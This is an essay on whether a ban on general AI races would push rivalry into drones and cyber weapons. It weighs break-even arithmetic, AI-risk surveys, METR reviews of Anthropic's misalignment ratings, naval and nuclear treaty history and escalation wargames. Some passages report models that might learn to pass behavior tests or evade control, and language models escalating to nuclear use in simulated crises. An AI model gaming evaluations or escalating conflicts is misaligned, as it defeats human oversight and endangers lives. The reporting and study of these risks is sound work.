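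The model's definition of "pause" is a bigger problem. A pausing state keeps its chance of winning, so when both pause, one of them still ends up with a safe superintelligence. Under a lasting ban, neither would get one. If a ban were worth nothing to either side and a cheater were certain to win, each side would do better by cheating until C reached about 5.7. Human extinction may still easily exceed that value, but the case for a ban would depend more on catching cheaters, which the model leaves out. Two of the seven authors, including Aguirre, work for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper is partly a defense of a policy its authors already favored.

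### How well the models fit a race in narrow weapons

Some of the reasoning applies easily to narrow military systems. A defense ministry that skips tests can field a drone or a cyber tool sooner, and it has more reason to skip them if it fears and dislikes its rival.

In all three models the race stops when somebody wins, but nobody wins a contest in drones for good. The losers' drones are also in service along with the winner's, so the danger accumulates with every system that any army deploys. If twenty new systems each had an independent 1 percent chance of causing a grave accident, the chance of at least one such accident would be about 18 percent. The number of competitors therefore probably matters more in narrow weapons than in the race to general AI, since small drones and software spread to many countries.

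The models also assume that a disaster harms everyone. Most accidents with narrow weapons hurt the people nearby, and only those that set off a major war harm both rivals. An accident therefore does less damage, but the fear of one also does less to restrain governments. In the work by Roussel and his colleagues, states pause only because they fear the catastrophe. A general who expects a faulty drone swarm to kill some bystanders has much less reason to wait. Losing a race for narrow weapons also matters less, at least to a country with a second-strike force, so the desperation that drives the race to general AI should be weaker. A permitted race is therefore likely to involve many small risks instead of one enormous one, and none of these models can add up the small ones.

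Information about rivals may also affect the two kinds of race differently. Knowing that a rival is close behind encourages recklessness when the first to finish takes everything, but in a race with no finish line, learning that a feared weapon does not exist or does not work could calm the race.

### A break-even calculation

A simple inequality can put both dangers on the same scale. The numbers that follow are an illustration and come from no study. Let g be the chance of loss of control in an open race, r the share of that chance that channeling removes, and d the chance of major war that channeling adds, all over the same period. L(control) and L(war) are the losses. Channeling pays when

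r × g × L(control) > d × L(war).

Suppose that g is 10 percent, that channeling removes half of it, that loss of control would kill all 8 billion people and that a major war would kill 1 billion. The left side is then 400 million expected deaths avoided, and channeling reduces expected deaths overall unless it raises the chance of war by 40 percentage points or more. If g is instead 1 percent and channeling removes only a fifth of it, channeling avoids 16 million expected deaths, and an extra 1.6 percentage points of war risk cancels that benefit. Neither set of assumptions is outlandish, yet the increase in war risk needed to cancel the benefit is 25 times larger under the first than under the second.

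The value of r depends on spillover, meaning how much competition in a permitted field changes the chance that the forbidden race resumes or its dangers appear anyway. Suppose an agreement that lasts removes 60 percent of the risk, while one that collapses makes the race 20 percent more dangerous than if nobody had signed it. If the agreement has an even chance of lasting, r is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.2. If it has a one in four chance, r is zero, and channeling gives no protection from loss of control. If the chance is lower still, channeling makes loss of control more likely.

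Channeling could also make war less likely, since d is a net effect and could be negative. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues, much as Aguirre does, that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons for a rival to attack. According to the paper, a racing state can escape this danger only if its rivals do not understand the stakes, the project stays secret, or the rivals believe they can win the race themselves. If closing the general race removed 3 points of war risk and the diverted military competition added 2, d would be −1, and channeling would be worthwhile even if g were close to zero, as long as r was not negative.

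That argument assumes that superintelligence would bring a sudden and decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman adopt this premise to criticize people who already hold it, and they note that if superintelligence brought only gradual gains, other countries could keep up. Countries would then have less reason to attack, and a treaty would remove less war risk.

Extinction would also prevent the lives of people not yet born. If there would otherwise be 100 billion of them, counting them raises the break-even point in the pessimistic case from 1.6 points to about 22, which seems to favor channeling heavily. But a nuclear war might also end in extinction or a permanent collapse. If a major war had a 10 percent chance of ending that way, the break-even point would fall back to about 1.8 points. At a 1 percent chance, it would be about 10. So counting future generations settles the argument only if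 one also thinks that humanity would almost certainly recover from the war.

### What AI researchers expect

The largest survey on the first input is now mainly of historical interest. In the fall of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or journals the year before, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). About 15 percent of those they contacted took part. Respondents asked about extinction saw only one of three wordings of the question.

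| Event whose probability researchers estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Width of the middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points |
| Future AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points |

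The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on how the question was worded, 41 to 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more.

The second row should be no larger than the first, because inability to control AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the groups' answers were inconsistent. Grace and colleagues found bigger framing effects elsewhere. The combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but didn't give them the same chance for every occupation until 2116. They also describe related research in which college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on whether the question included examples of rare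 events and their odds.

None of the three wordings measures g, the chance of disaster if the race stays open, because a researcher who expected governments to step in would have given an answer lower than g. The questions also combine extinction with disempowerment. If people survived under machines they couldn't overrule, 8 billion lives would not be lost, however bad that world might be.

The newer *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event (2026)* uses wording closer to g but has a much less representative sample. It reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of the first question, with a parenthetical note about "unimpeded" development. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5 percent, and the median fell in the 40 to 60 percent range. People who attend an event about the end of humanity are likely to be worried already. The study lists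 this as one reason for the gap between these answers and the earlier ones, along with the changed wording, the use of ranges instead of exact numbers, and two years of rapid AI progress, but it can't separate the effects of these factors.

If r is one half and the losses keep their original values, the researchers' median estimate of 5 percent would justify up to 20 extra percentage points of war risk, and the Harvard mean would justify any increase.

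### What reviews of current systems can add

Direct tests of AI systems might be a better source than surveys, which collect opinions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims that people did not intend) as low, up from "very low" in the company's previous rating, as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report (2026)* notes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, had rated the sabotage risk from an earlier model as very low but not negligible in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report (2026)*, partly because the model had been in use for weeks without a major incident.

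METR gave its verdict on the August rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or to training meant to make models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

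A low rating of this kind is weak evidence about g. It covers one company's models at one date, while g concerns systems that nobody has built. More importantly, the rating rests on the models' limited ability, which a race would change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November and drew on much wider access to the company's data. It also judged the risk of catastrophe low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

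Better reviews may not help soon. After a run of incidents with misbehaving models, Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of loss-of-control risk was "nascent." There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape control. A good score on a test of behavior could mean that training had taught the model to pass the test. She thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead, whereas a treaty would have to last for years.

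### Forecasts of nuclear war

Forecasts of war have a firmer basis in one respect, because they can draw on eight decades of experience with nuclear weapons, but two nuclear-armed powers have never fought a nuclear war. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a tournament in which participants estimated the chance that each danger would cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests, gave nuclear weapons a 4 percent chance of causing one by 2100 and AI about 2 percent. Specialists in each subject gave 8 percent for nuclear weapons and 12 percent for AI. The two groups disagreed about which danger was larger, and months of exchanging arguments did little to bring their estimates closer.

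A later study by the institute, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), used a nearer date and a lower death threshold. The median expert saw a 5 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster saw 1 percent.

Those figures help to judge the two break-even points. In the optimistic case, channeling would have to raise the chance of war from 5 percent to 45 percent before it failed, and drones and cyber tools alone seem unlikely to do that. In the pessimistic case, a rise to 6.6 percent would be enough, and one new source of false alarms might cause it. A war that kills a billion people is less likely than one that kills 10 million, so the true starting point is probably lower and the chance of war would have to rise by a larger proportion.

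These are estimates of the total risk of nuclear war. The inequality requires the change in that risk that channeling would cause, and the surveys and forecasts described here contain no question about that change or about r. A forecaster could in principle estimate both by giving probabilities for a world with a treaty and a world without one, but the answers would depend on the treaty's terms, who joined and how much money moved into weapons.

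The inputs r and d also tend to move in opposite directions. A frightening clash between automated forces would make war more likely, which raises d, and could drive both governments out of the agreement, which lowers r. A stable agreement with reliable inspections would lower d and raise r. It is therefore a mistake to combine an optimistic guess about r with a pessimistic one about d, or to treat the middle of each range as the most likely case. Two people can agree on how dangerous general AI is and still reach opposite conclusions, because one of them expects the permitted competition to stay calm enough for the treaty to survive.

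## Past treaties that closed one field and left others open

At least three times in the twentieth century, rival powers limited or banned one part of an arms race and kept competing in the rest, with mixed results. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, and the navies turned to smaller warships, which led to a bitter but survivable quarrel. The Partial Test Ban of 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the open air, and most testing moved underground, sparing the public most of the fallout. The SALT I accords of 1972 limited missile launchers, and the superpowers put more warheads on each missile, which made the nuclear balance more dangerous.

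### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned much larger battle fleets. At Washington they agreed to stop building capital ships (battleships and the faster but less protected battlecruisers) for ten years and to keep their fleets in a ratio of 5:5:3, with Japan taking the smallest share. France and Italy accepted even smaller shares, and similar ratios applied to aircraft carriers. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), the United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000. The powers also promised not to add fortifications on many Pacific islands, so the American and Japanese fleets lacked the forward bases they would have needed to attack each other.

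The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, the fast, lightly armored ships that scouted for the battle fleet and protected or raided merchant shipping. It limited only their size, to 10,000 tons each, and their guns, to 8-inch caliber. It set no limit on the number of destroyers or submarines either. American Foreign Relations' encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Disarmament Between the world wars 1919 1939* reports that attempts to restrict submarines failed and that nobody found a formula for the smaller warships. *The British Government and the Naval Disarmament Conference in Geneva (1927)* (Szudarek, 2014) attributes the lack of a limit on cruiser numbers to French objections.

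The international relations scholar Hedley Bull judged that the treaty "channelled competition into the field of cruisers, destroyers, and submarines." *The Urge to Compete* (Gray, 1974) quotes this remark and Bull's observation that within two years every signatory was laying down cruisers of the maximum permitted size. No navy had a modern cruiser built to those limits in 1922, but the upper limit then became the standard design. The numbers below come mainly from *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (Braisted, 1991) and from a statement by Britain's navy minister in *First Lord Explains* (British Official Wireless).

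| Cruisers with 8-inch guns | 1927 | Early 1930, including planned ships | Under the London treaty of 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 13 under construction | 18 | 15 |
| United States | 8 authorized, 2 of them begun | 23 | 18 |
| Japan | 8 under construction or planned | 12, with more expected | 12 |

Competition in lighter cruisers was less even. Japan had laid down thirteen since 1918, the United States eight and Britain none, according to figures the minister gave Parliament in July 1930 (Hansard, 1930).

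In 1927 the three main naval powers met at Geneva to extend the limits to smaller ships, and Britain and the United States quarreled over cruisers. The United States had few overseas bases and wanted large, long-range cruisers. Britain had worldwide shipping routes to patrol and wanted seventy or more cruisers, many of them small. Braisted reports that the British program came to about 600,000 tons, twice the ceiling that American admirals had recommended. Neither navy believed that equal tonnage would mean equal strength. Winston Churchill, then Britain's finance minister, reportedly told the cabinet that Britain would use up its allowance on small ships for policing the empire while the Americans built cruisers for battle. The Spectator (1927) took this account from Lord Cecil, one of the British delegates. American admirals, in turn, suspected Britain of trying to forbid the only type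 of cruiser that suited them. At one point Cecil became so abusive toward Admiral Hilary Jones that the head of the American delegation threatened to leave. The conference failed, and Congress authorized more cruisers.

Three years later, in London, politicians took over from the admirals and reached a deal. They relied partly on a "yardstick," a formula that converted ships of different size, age and gunpower into a common unit. Jones rated a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun because it fired faster and was just as effective at normal battle ranges. The General Board, the senior officers who advised the US Navy on policy, complained that such values were subjective, and the Americans kept theirs secret from the British. The secretary of state later recalled that Jones had once called the formula camouflage. Still, it let two governments that wanted an agreement describe unequal fleets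 as equal.

The London treaty capped the race but did not reverse it. Two weeks before the navy minister's statement on cruisers, a member of Parliament complained that all three fleets would grow. Hansard lists the cruisers then in service and under twenty years old at 327,111 tons for the British Empire, 90,500 for the United States and 166,815 for Japan. The treaty allowed them 339,000, 323,500 and 208,850 tons, respectively. The minister called the comparison unfair because it ignored ships under construction and what each navy would have built by 1936 without a treaty.

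The cruiser race did not bring Britain and the United States close to war, although American officers prepared for one. Extra cruisers would have helped in a long war over shipping, but they gave neither side much hope of disarming the other in a surprise attack. Cruisers also took years to build in public view, so each government had time to respond and negotiate.

In the Pacific, the danger fell in the 1920s and rose in the 1930s, and people still disagree about how much the treaties caused either change. Costlow (2022) makes the critics' case in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, arguing that Congress hesitated to pay for new ships that the next treaty might force it to scrap, and that Britain and the United States were then slow to rearm as Japan grew more aggressive. By September 1941, the Japanese government had warned in a document that American naval power would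 overtake Japan's after the following autumn. Japan attacked that December, while it still had the advantage.

Hoffman, a US Marine Corps officer who taught history at the Naval Academy, defended the treaties in an article for naval readers. He notes that from 1923 to 1932 Congress authorized fewer ships than the treaties allowed, including only one aircraft carrier, so the limits can hardly have held back American building. He estimates that without the Washington treaty Japan would have had 55 percent of American strength in capital ships instead of 60, a small difference. Japan gained most where there was no limit. By 1927 it had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers finished or under construction, compared with 155,000 for the United States, and the London treaty then stopped the gap from widening. Costlow's point about Congress partly answers Hoffman, because expecting more treaties may have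 been one reason for not building. But Hoffman's argument is stronger, because the US public was also tired of war and Congress had begun cutting naval spending before the Washington conference met.

Extending the limits caused political turmoil in Japan. Roger Dingman recounts in a history for the U.S. Naval Institute that Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi needed the emperor's help to win approval for the London treaty. A gunman shot him six weeks later, and he eventually died of the wound. Admirals who opposed the treaty then drove its supporters out of influential posts. Japan demanded full equality, walked out of the next conference in January 1936 and soon resumed building battleships, which the treaties had stopped for about fourteen years.

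Hardly anyone foresaw that navies barred by the treaties from building battleships would put more effort into aircraft carriers. Hoffman writes that the first two large American carriers existed only because of the treaty. In December 1941, aircraft from six Japanese carriers opened the Pacific war by bombing the American fleet in harbor. A carrier could strike without warning from hundreds of miles away, so it was worse for crisis stability than the battleship it displaced. Navies would probably have developed carriers anyway, and the treaty did limit them, but in 1922 they looked like a minor field.

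### Launchers and warheads

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side only two small sites for shooting down incoming missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for five years, leaving the United States with 1,054 land-based missiles and the Soviet Union with about 1,600. Both governments could still replace old missiles with better ones, improve their missiles' accuracy and fit them with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads to separate targets.

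SALT I capped the number of missiles but not the number of warheads each could carry. In June 1972 a White House official counted about 5,900 American warheads and 3,700 Soviet ones. According to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), the Soviet Union began deploying missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads (MIRVs) in 1974 and then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. Some intelligence projections had that force reaching 14,000 warheads by the mid-1980s, but it reached about 6,400.

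MIRVs give an advantage to the side that strikes first. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and a warhead has a 70 percent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at.

| | One warhead per missile | Eight warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 1,000 | 250 |
| Warheads aimed at each silo | 1 | 2 |
| Victim's missiles left | 300 | 90 |
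| Attacker's missiles left | 0 | 750 |

If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses up its whole force and the victim still has 300 missiles. If each carries eight, the attacker keeps 6,000 warheads and the victim keeps 720. An attacker destroys more missiles than it uses whenever the number of warheads per missile, multiplied by the chance that each warhead destroys its target, is greater than one. The side that fears such an attack has a reason to launch on warning, before the incoming warheads land, which leaves its leaders only minutes to find out whether the warning is real.

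American officials knew this before they signed. According to Kieninger's account, which is based on government archives, the US arms control agency made a similar calculation in 1969. It multiplied 400 large Soviet missiles by eight warheads each and got 3,200, about three for every American silo. Gerard Smith, the agency's director and chief negotiator, proposed that both sides "stop where we are," with no MIRVs and no missile defenses. He warned Nixon and his advisers that leaving weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels."

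There was little time to act on the warning, because satellites and radar could detect flight tests of MIRVs, but once the tests were over, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile carried. The United States had flown seven tests by June 1969 and planned twenty-one more over the next year. Nixon forbade Smith to put his proposal to the Soviet Union. In April 1970, to satisfy Congress, the White House offered a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs but required on-site inspections that it expected Moscow to refuse. The Soviet counteroffer would have banned production and deployment but not testing, so that Soviet engineers could catch up. The American tests were complete by that summer.

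Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger left MIRVs unrestricted because they thought the United States would win that competition. Kissinger told senators in 1972 that the agreement confined competition to technology, where America had a significant advantage. Less than a year later, he privately warned that even equal numbers of MIRVs would make it "a first strike world again."

It is harder to say how much the danger of war rose. The Pentagon's official history, *SALT II*, holds that the accords made the arms race worse and increased the incentive to strike first because they left MIRVs and modernization unrestricted. It also shows that many officials doubted the threat. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a successful Soviet strike on the American silos would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible." MIRVs did increase the reward for striking first, but that reward stayed small because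 missiles on submarines would have survived to retaliate.

SALT I also has a reasonable defense. It stopped the Soviet Union from adding launchers, and without it the number of launchers and the number of warheads on each might both have grown. The limits on missile defense may have mattered more, since heavy defenses would have given each side a reason to build even more warheads to get through them. The accords did not create MIRVs either, as President Johnson had approved them in 1965. Kieninger concedes that nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's proposal, so the fairest criticism is that the White House never tried to find out.

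### Nuclear tests in the air and underground

The Partial Test Ban closed a field in which the tests themselves were doing harm. In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union exploded about 175 nuclear devices, most of them in the atmosphere, and radioactive strontium from such tests was collecting in children's bones. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

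The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did not ban underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to verify such a ban. Small explosions sometimes looked like earthquakes on seismometers, so the United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

The 1963 test ban still allowed underground tests, and the two superpowers carried out more than 1,100 of them over the next three decades. American laboratories used these tests to develop warheads for the first MIRVed missiles, which a 1972 agreement failed to limit. India, which had signed the test ban, exploded its first nuclear device underground in 1974 without violating the treaty.

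The average person's yearly radiation dose from fallout nevertheless fell from a peak of about 0.11 millisieverts in 1963, roughly a twentieth of the natural background, to about 0.005 by the end of the century. France and China did not join the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but on a much smaller scale than the superpowers had.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty probably did little to change the danger of war directly. It came during a thaw after the Cuban missile crisis, so any calming effect is hard to separate from that of the thaw. It may also have made a complete test ban harder to get, because a public that no longer worried about fallout had less reason to press for one. Governments did not finish negotiating a complete ban until 1996. A treaty against superintelligence could likewise make it harder to restrict narrow AI weapons if voters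 concluded that the AI problem had been solved.

### Why the results differed

The negotiators knew about every one of the main gaps in these treaties, so oversight cannot explain why channeling went badly in some cases. They left cruisers and underground tests open because they could not agree on limits. MIRVs were the most deliberate choice, yet they had the worst result. Nixon and Kissinger had chosen them to gain an advantage, which lasted only until the Soviet Union caught up.

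The results depended more on the kind of competition each treaty left open. Moving nuclear tests underground removed most of the harm that the test ban was meant to stop. Cruisers caused friction but offered little reward for a surprise attack. MIRVs, which put several independently targeted warheads on one missile, made each launcher a greater threat to the other side's launchers, so competition shifted to something more dangerous than what the agreement had limited.

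It also mattered whether governments could close the gap later. Anyone could count cruisers after a navy had built them, so the London conference could still limit them eight years on. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The chance for an easily verified ban on MIRVs lasted about two years. The United States and Russia did not agree to remove them from land-based missiles until 1993, and that treaty never took effect.

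This weakens the argument that states need to verify only the field they close, because they may later want to limit drones or cyber tools too. Much military software is hard to verify, as MIRVs were, because an inspector who looks at a drone cannot see what its latest update lets it do. The parallel is most worrying for systems that could find submarines and mobile missiles, because limits on those systems would be easiest to agree on before either side had a working version.

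A cap on computation, like SALT I's cap on launchers, limits only one factor, so the draft ban by Scher and colleagues also restricts research into more efficient training. The draft has no similar rule for narrow military systems.

### How far the comparison can go

Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and they are famous partly because the rivalry moved somewhere visible. A treaty that closed a field without diverting much effort elsewhere would be easier to miss. *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, concluded that the agreements between the world wars offer precedent for "nearly any sophisticated argument one chooses to advance."

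Without the Washington treaty, navies might still have built many cruisers in the 1920s, along with more battleships. The American MIRV program was seven years old when Nixon signed SALT I, and the United States was already doing much of its nuclear testing underground by 1962. In each case, some of the competition that the agreement seems to have diverted had already begun. Critics therefore tend to overstate the harm the treaties caused, but defenders cannot prove that a worse race would have taken place without them.

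Software differs from ships and missiles in ways that mostly make channeling harder. A navy needed years to build a cruiser and could not turn it into a battleship. A military can copy a program to thousands of machines in a day, and some of what engineers learn from building narrow systems may help them build general ones. People also gave the orders to fire warships' guns and missiles, and none of the three treaties left open a field in which weapons could make that decision themselves.

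## Wargames and experiments on escalation

No two nuclear powers have yet faced each other in a crisis with largely automated forces, so researchers study hypothetical ones. In a wargame, players act as leaders or military staff, and the organizers record what they decide and why. In a survey experiment, people read slightly different versions of the same story and answer the same questions. Both methods let a researcher change one detail, such as whether a lost aircraft had a crew, and keep everything else the same. The results favor channeling in studies of how people respond to a single drone shootdown or cyberattack. They are less favorable in scenarios where machines act faster than people can follow, or where one side has a secret way to disable the other's nuclear command.

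### A lost drone and a lost crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Unlike the drone, the jet had a crew, but the two cases may also have differed in other ways. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, designed an experiment to isolate the effect of the crew.

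He recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them at random into seven teams. Each team played a US military planning cell in a crisis involving Dakastan, a fictional ally in a territorial dispute with its neighbor Katunia. A Katunian missile had just destroyed an American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died. The teams then had half an hour to write a response plan for their commander.

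All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes on Katunia, and two of them also sent forces across the border to bring back the bodies. None of the four teams that had lost a drone recommended strikes. They preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force near the border. With only seven teams, chance could explain this result, but not easily. If three of the teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they lost, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed group only one time in 35.

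The players' conversations help explain the difference. Those who had lost a drone joked about it, and one said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Those who had lost a crew talked about retaliation and about never leaving the dead behind. Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar story to 158 American officers and asked them to choose one of five responses, from doing nothing to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even one whose pilot had survived.

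This is good evidence that leaders find it easier to hold back after losing a machine than after losing a crew. But drones may also make such losses more common. Governments will send a drone on missions for which they would not risk a crew, and another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames indicated that people are more willing to shoot down a rival's aircraft if it is a drone. Suppose, for illustration, that losing a crewed aircraft leads to strikes 10 percent of the time and losing a drone 2 percent. If rivals shot down drones five times as often, drone losses would lead to just as many strikes.

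The restraint also has limits. Several players worried that ignoring the loss would invite attacks on crewed aircraft, and one team threatened to use force the next time. Lin-Greenberg expects patience to run out after repeated losses, and sooner in a country with few drones. In a later book, described in MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder." Leaders gain more options between a protest and an airstrike on a crewed base, but some leaders may use force in disputes where they otherwise would not have.

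A Predator has a human operator, and people in the game decided how to respond to its loss. The result may not hold for drones that choose targets and return fire by themselves.

### Cyberattacks that do the same damage

People also seem less inclined to retaliate after a cyberattack. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested this on the American public. In the design that Schneider presented in slides for the research firm NSI (2018), nine scenarios combine a cyber, conventional or nuclear attack on an American power plant with economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout. Kreps and Schneider reported in 2019 that people were less willing to support retaliation by force after a cyberattack than after a physical attack of similar magnitude.

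If leaders react in the same way, rivals could do each other a good deal of harm through computer networks without starting a shooting war. That would make cyber offense fairly safe to permit, but also more tempting, since attackers could expect a mild response. Schneider concluded that cyber operations are a poor way to deter other kinds of attack.

The survey measured public opinion about one attack, and officials in the middle of a crisis may react differently. Real cyber conflict has also been restrained so far. But an essay from the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organization, warns policymakers against relying on cyber operations as a way out of a crisis, partly because nobody has seen two nuclear-armed equals use them against each other in a military confrontation.

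### When machines set the pace

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the research organization RAND, describes a wargame that tested autonomy more directly. The game was set in a future where China was the dominant power in its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it. All of these countries had AI and autonomous systems. The researchers wanted to know whether a conflict could escalate at machine speed if machines made the decisions.

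In a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong recalls that her team had wondered whether robots might destroy only each other without anyone caring. But in the game, the fighting grew until people died, and after that, she says, "It was a different game." The machines had escalated in ways the players did not expect and could not manage.

This is consistent with Lin-Greenberg's finding, since the mood changed when the first people died. His players could stop and ask whether a drone was worth going to war over, but players in the RAND game had handed some of those decisions to machines. The fighting could therefore kill people before anyone had considered whether to let it go that far.

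Players also used autonomy as a threat, switching their systems to different levels of autonomy during the conflict to show resolve. A leader who lets machines return fire without permission makes a threat more believable because there may be no time to back down, but this also makes a false alarm more dangerous. Wong and her colleagues expected machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals between rivals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

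This game is weaker evidence than Lin-Greenberg's because every side had autonomous systems, so the researchers could not compare the outcome with the same crisis fought by people alone. The game makes flash escalation plausible but does not show how often it would happen. RAND called the report exploratory.

### A secret way into nuclear command

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a much larger experiment on what happens when hacking threatens nuclear weapons. Their wargame, described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, had 580 players in 115 teams, in places including the US Naval War College, Stanford University, Norway, Argentina and Thailand. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country. In the first scenario, a neighbor of equal strength stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and claimed the territory. In the second, the neighbor invaded, mobilized its nuclear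 forces and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

The researchers varied the security of each side's nuclear command system, the network through which leaders order a launch. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably prevent the rival from launching, though nobody knew for how long. Others learned that the rival had such a weapon against them. In a third group, both sides had the weapon, and in a fourth, neither did.

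| Team's position | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Has the cyber weapon, own command secure | 41% | 21% |
| Has the cyber weapon, own command vulnerable | 38% | 11% |
| No cyber weapon, own command vulnerable | 28% | 0% |
| No cyber weapon, own command secure | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 percent did, which is about ten teams at most, and all of them had the cyber weapon.

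In the game, teams that had only the weakness in nuclear command were the least likely to put their forces on alert in the second scenario. In these teams, 60 percent of players in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second thought the weakness had made them more cautious with nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would launch if they gave the order. Many strategists had instead expected a country unsure of its nuclear command to strike early.

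Jervis's reasoning about first strikes can explain this. A weakness in a country's nuclear command gives it a reason to strike early, because being attacked first would be worse, but also a reason to wait, because its own first strike is less likely to work. A weapon against the rival's command mainly makes striking first look more attractive. Of the teams that had the cyber weapon and a secure command, 45 percent used the weapon in the first scenario and 82 percent in the second. Schneider and colleagues think overconfidence in the weapon encouraged players to try to destroy the rival's nuclear forces, including with air strikes and special forces.

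Many of the vulnerable teams created a different danger by giving launch authority to lower-ranking commanders or planning to automate the launch, so that they could still retaliate. One team told its commanders to respond with nuclear weapons to either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network. Under that order, a hacker or a fault that looked like hacking could start a nuclear war.

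The cyber weapon in the game was stronger than any a government is likely to have. Schneider and colleagues chose it because, if even an extreme weapon had changed nothing, they could have dismissed weaker ones too. The percentages therefore don't show how likely nuclear use would be in a real crisis. The differences between the groups are more informative, although so few teams used nuclear weapons that the gap between 21 and 11 percent could be due to chance.

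In a real race between two cyber powers, each would probably have some way into the other's systems and some weaknesses of its own, much like the teams in the second row of the table. But a government may not know its own weaknesses, and earlier research reviewed by Schneider and colleagues found that people tend to overestimate their cyber capabilities and underestimate their vulnerabilities. Both governments could then behave like the teams in the first row, which were the most willing to use nuclear weapons. A treaty that channeled rivalry into cyber offense would need to keep cyber operations away from nuclear command, though that would be hard to verify.

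### Language models as national leaders

In another group of studies, language models make the decisions themselves. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and for no clear reason, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The answers overlapped considerably, but the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices shifted when the researchers changed the scenario. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies with far more capable ones.

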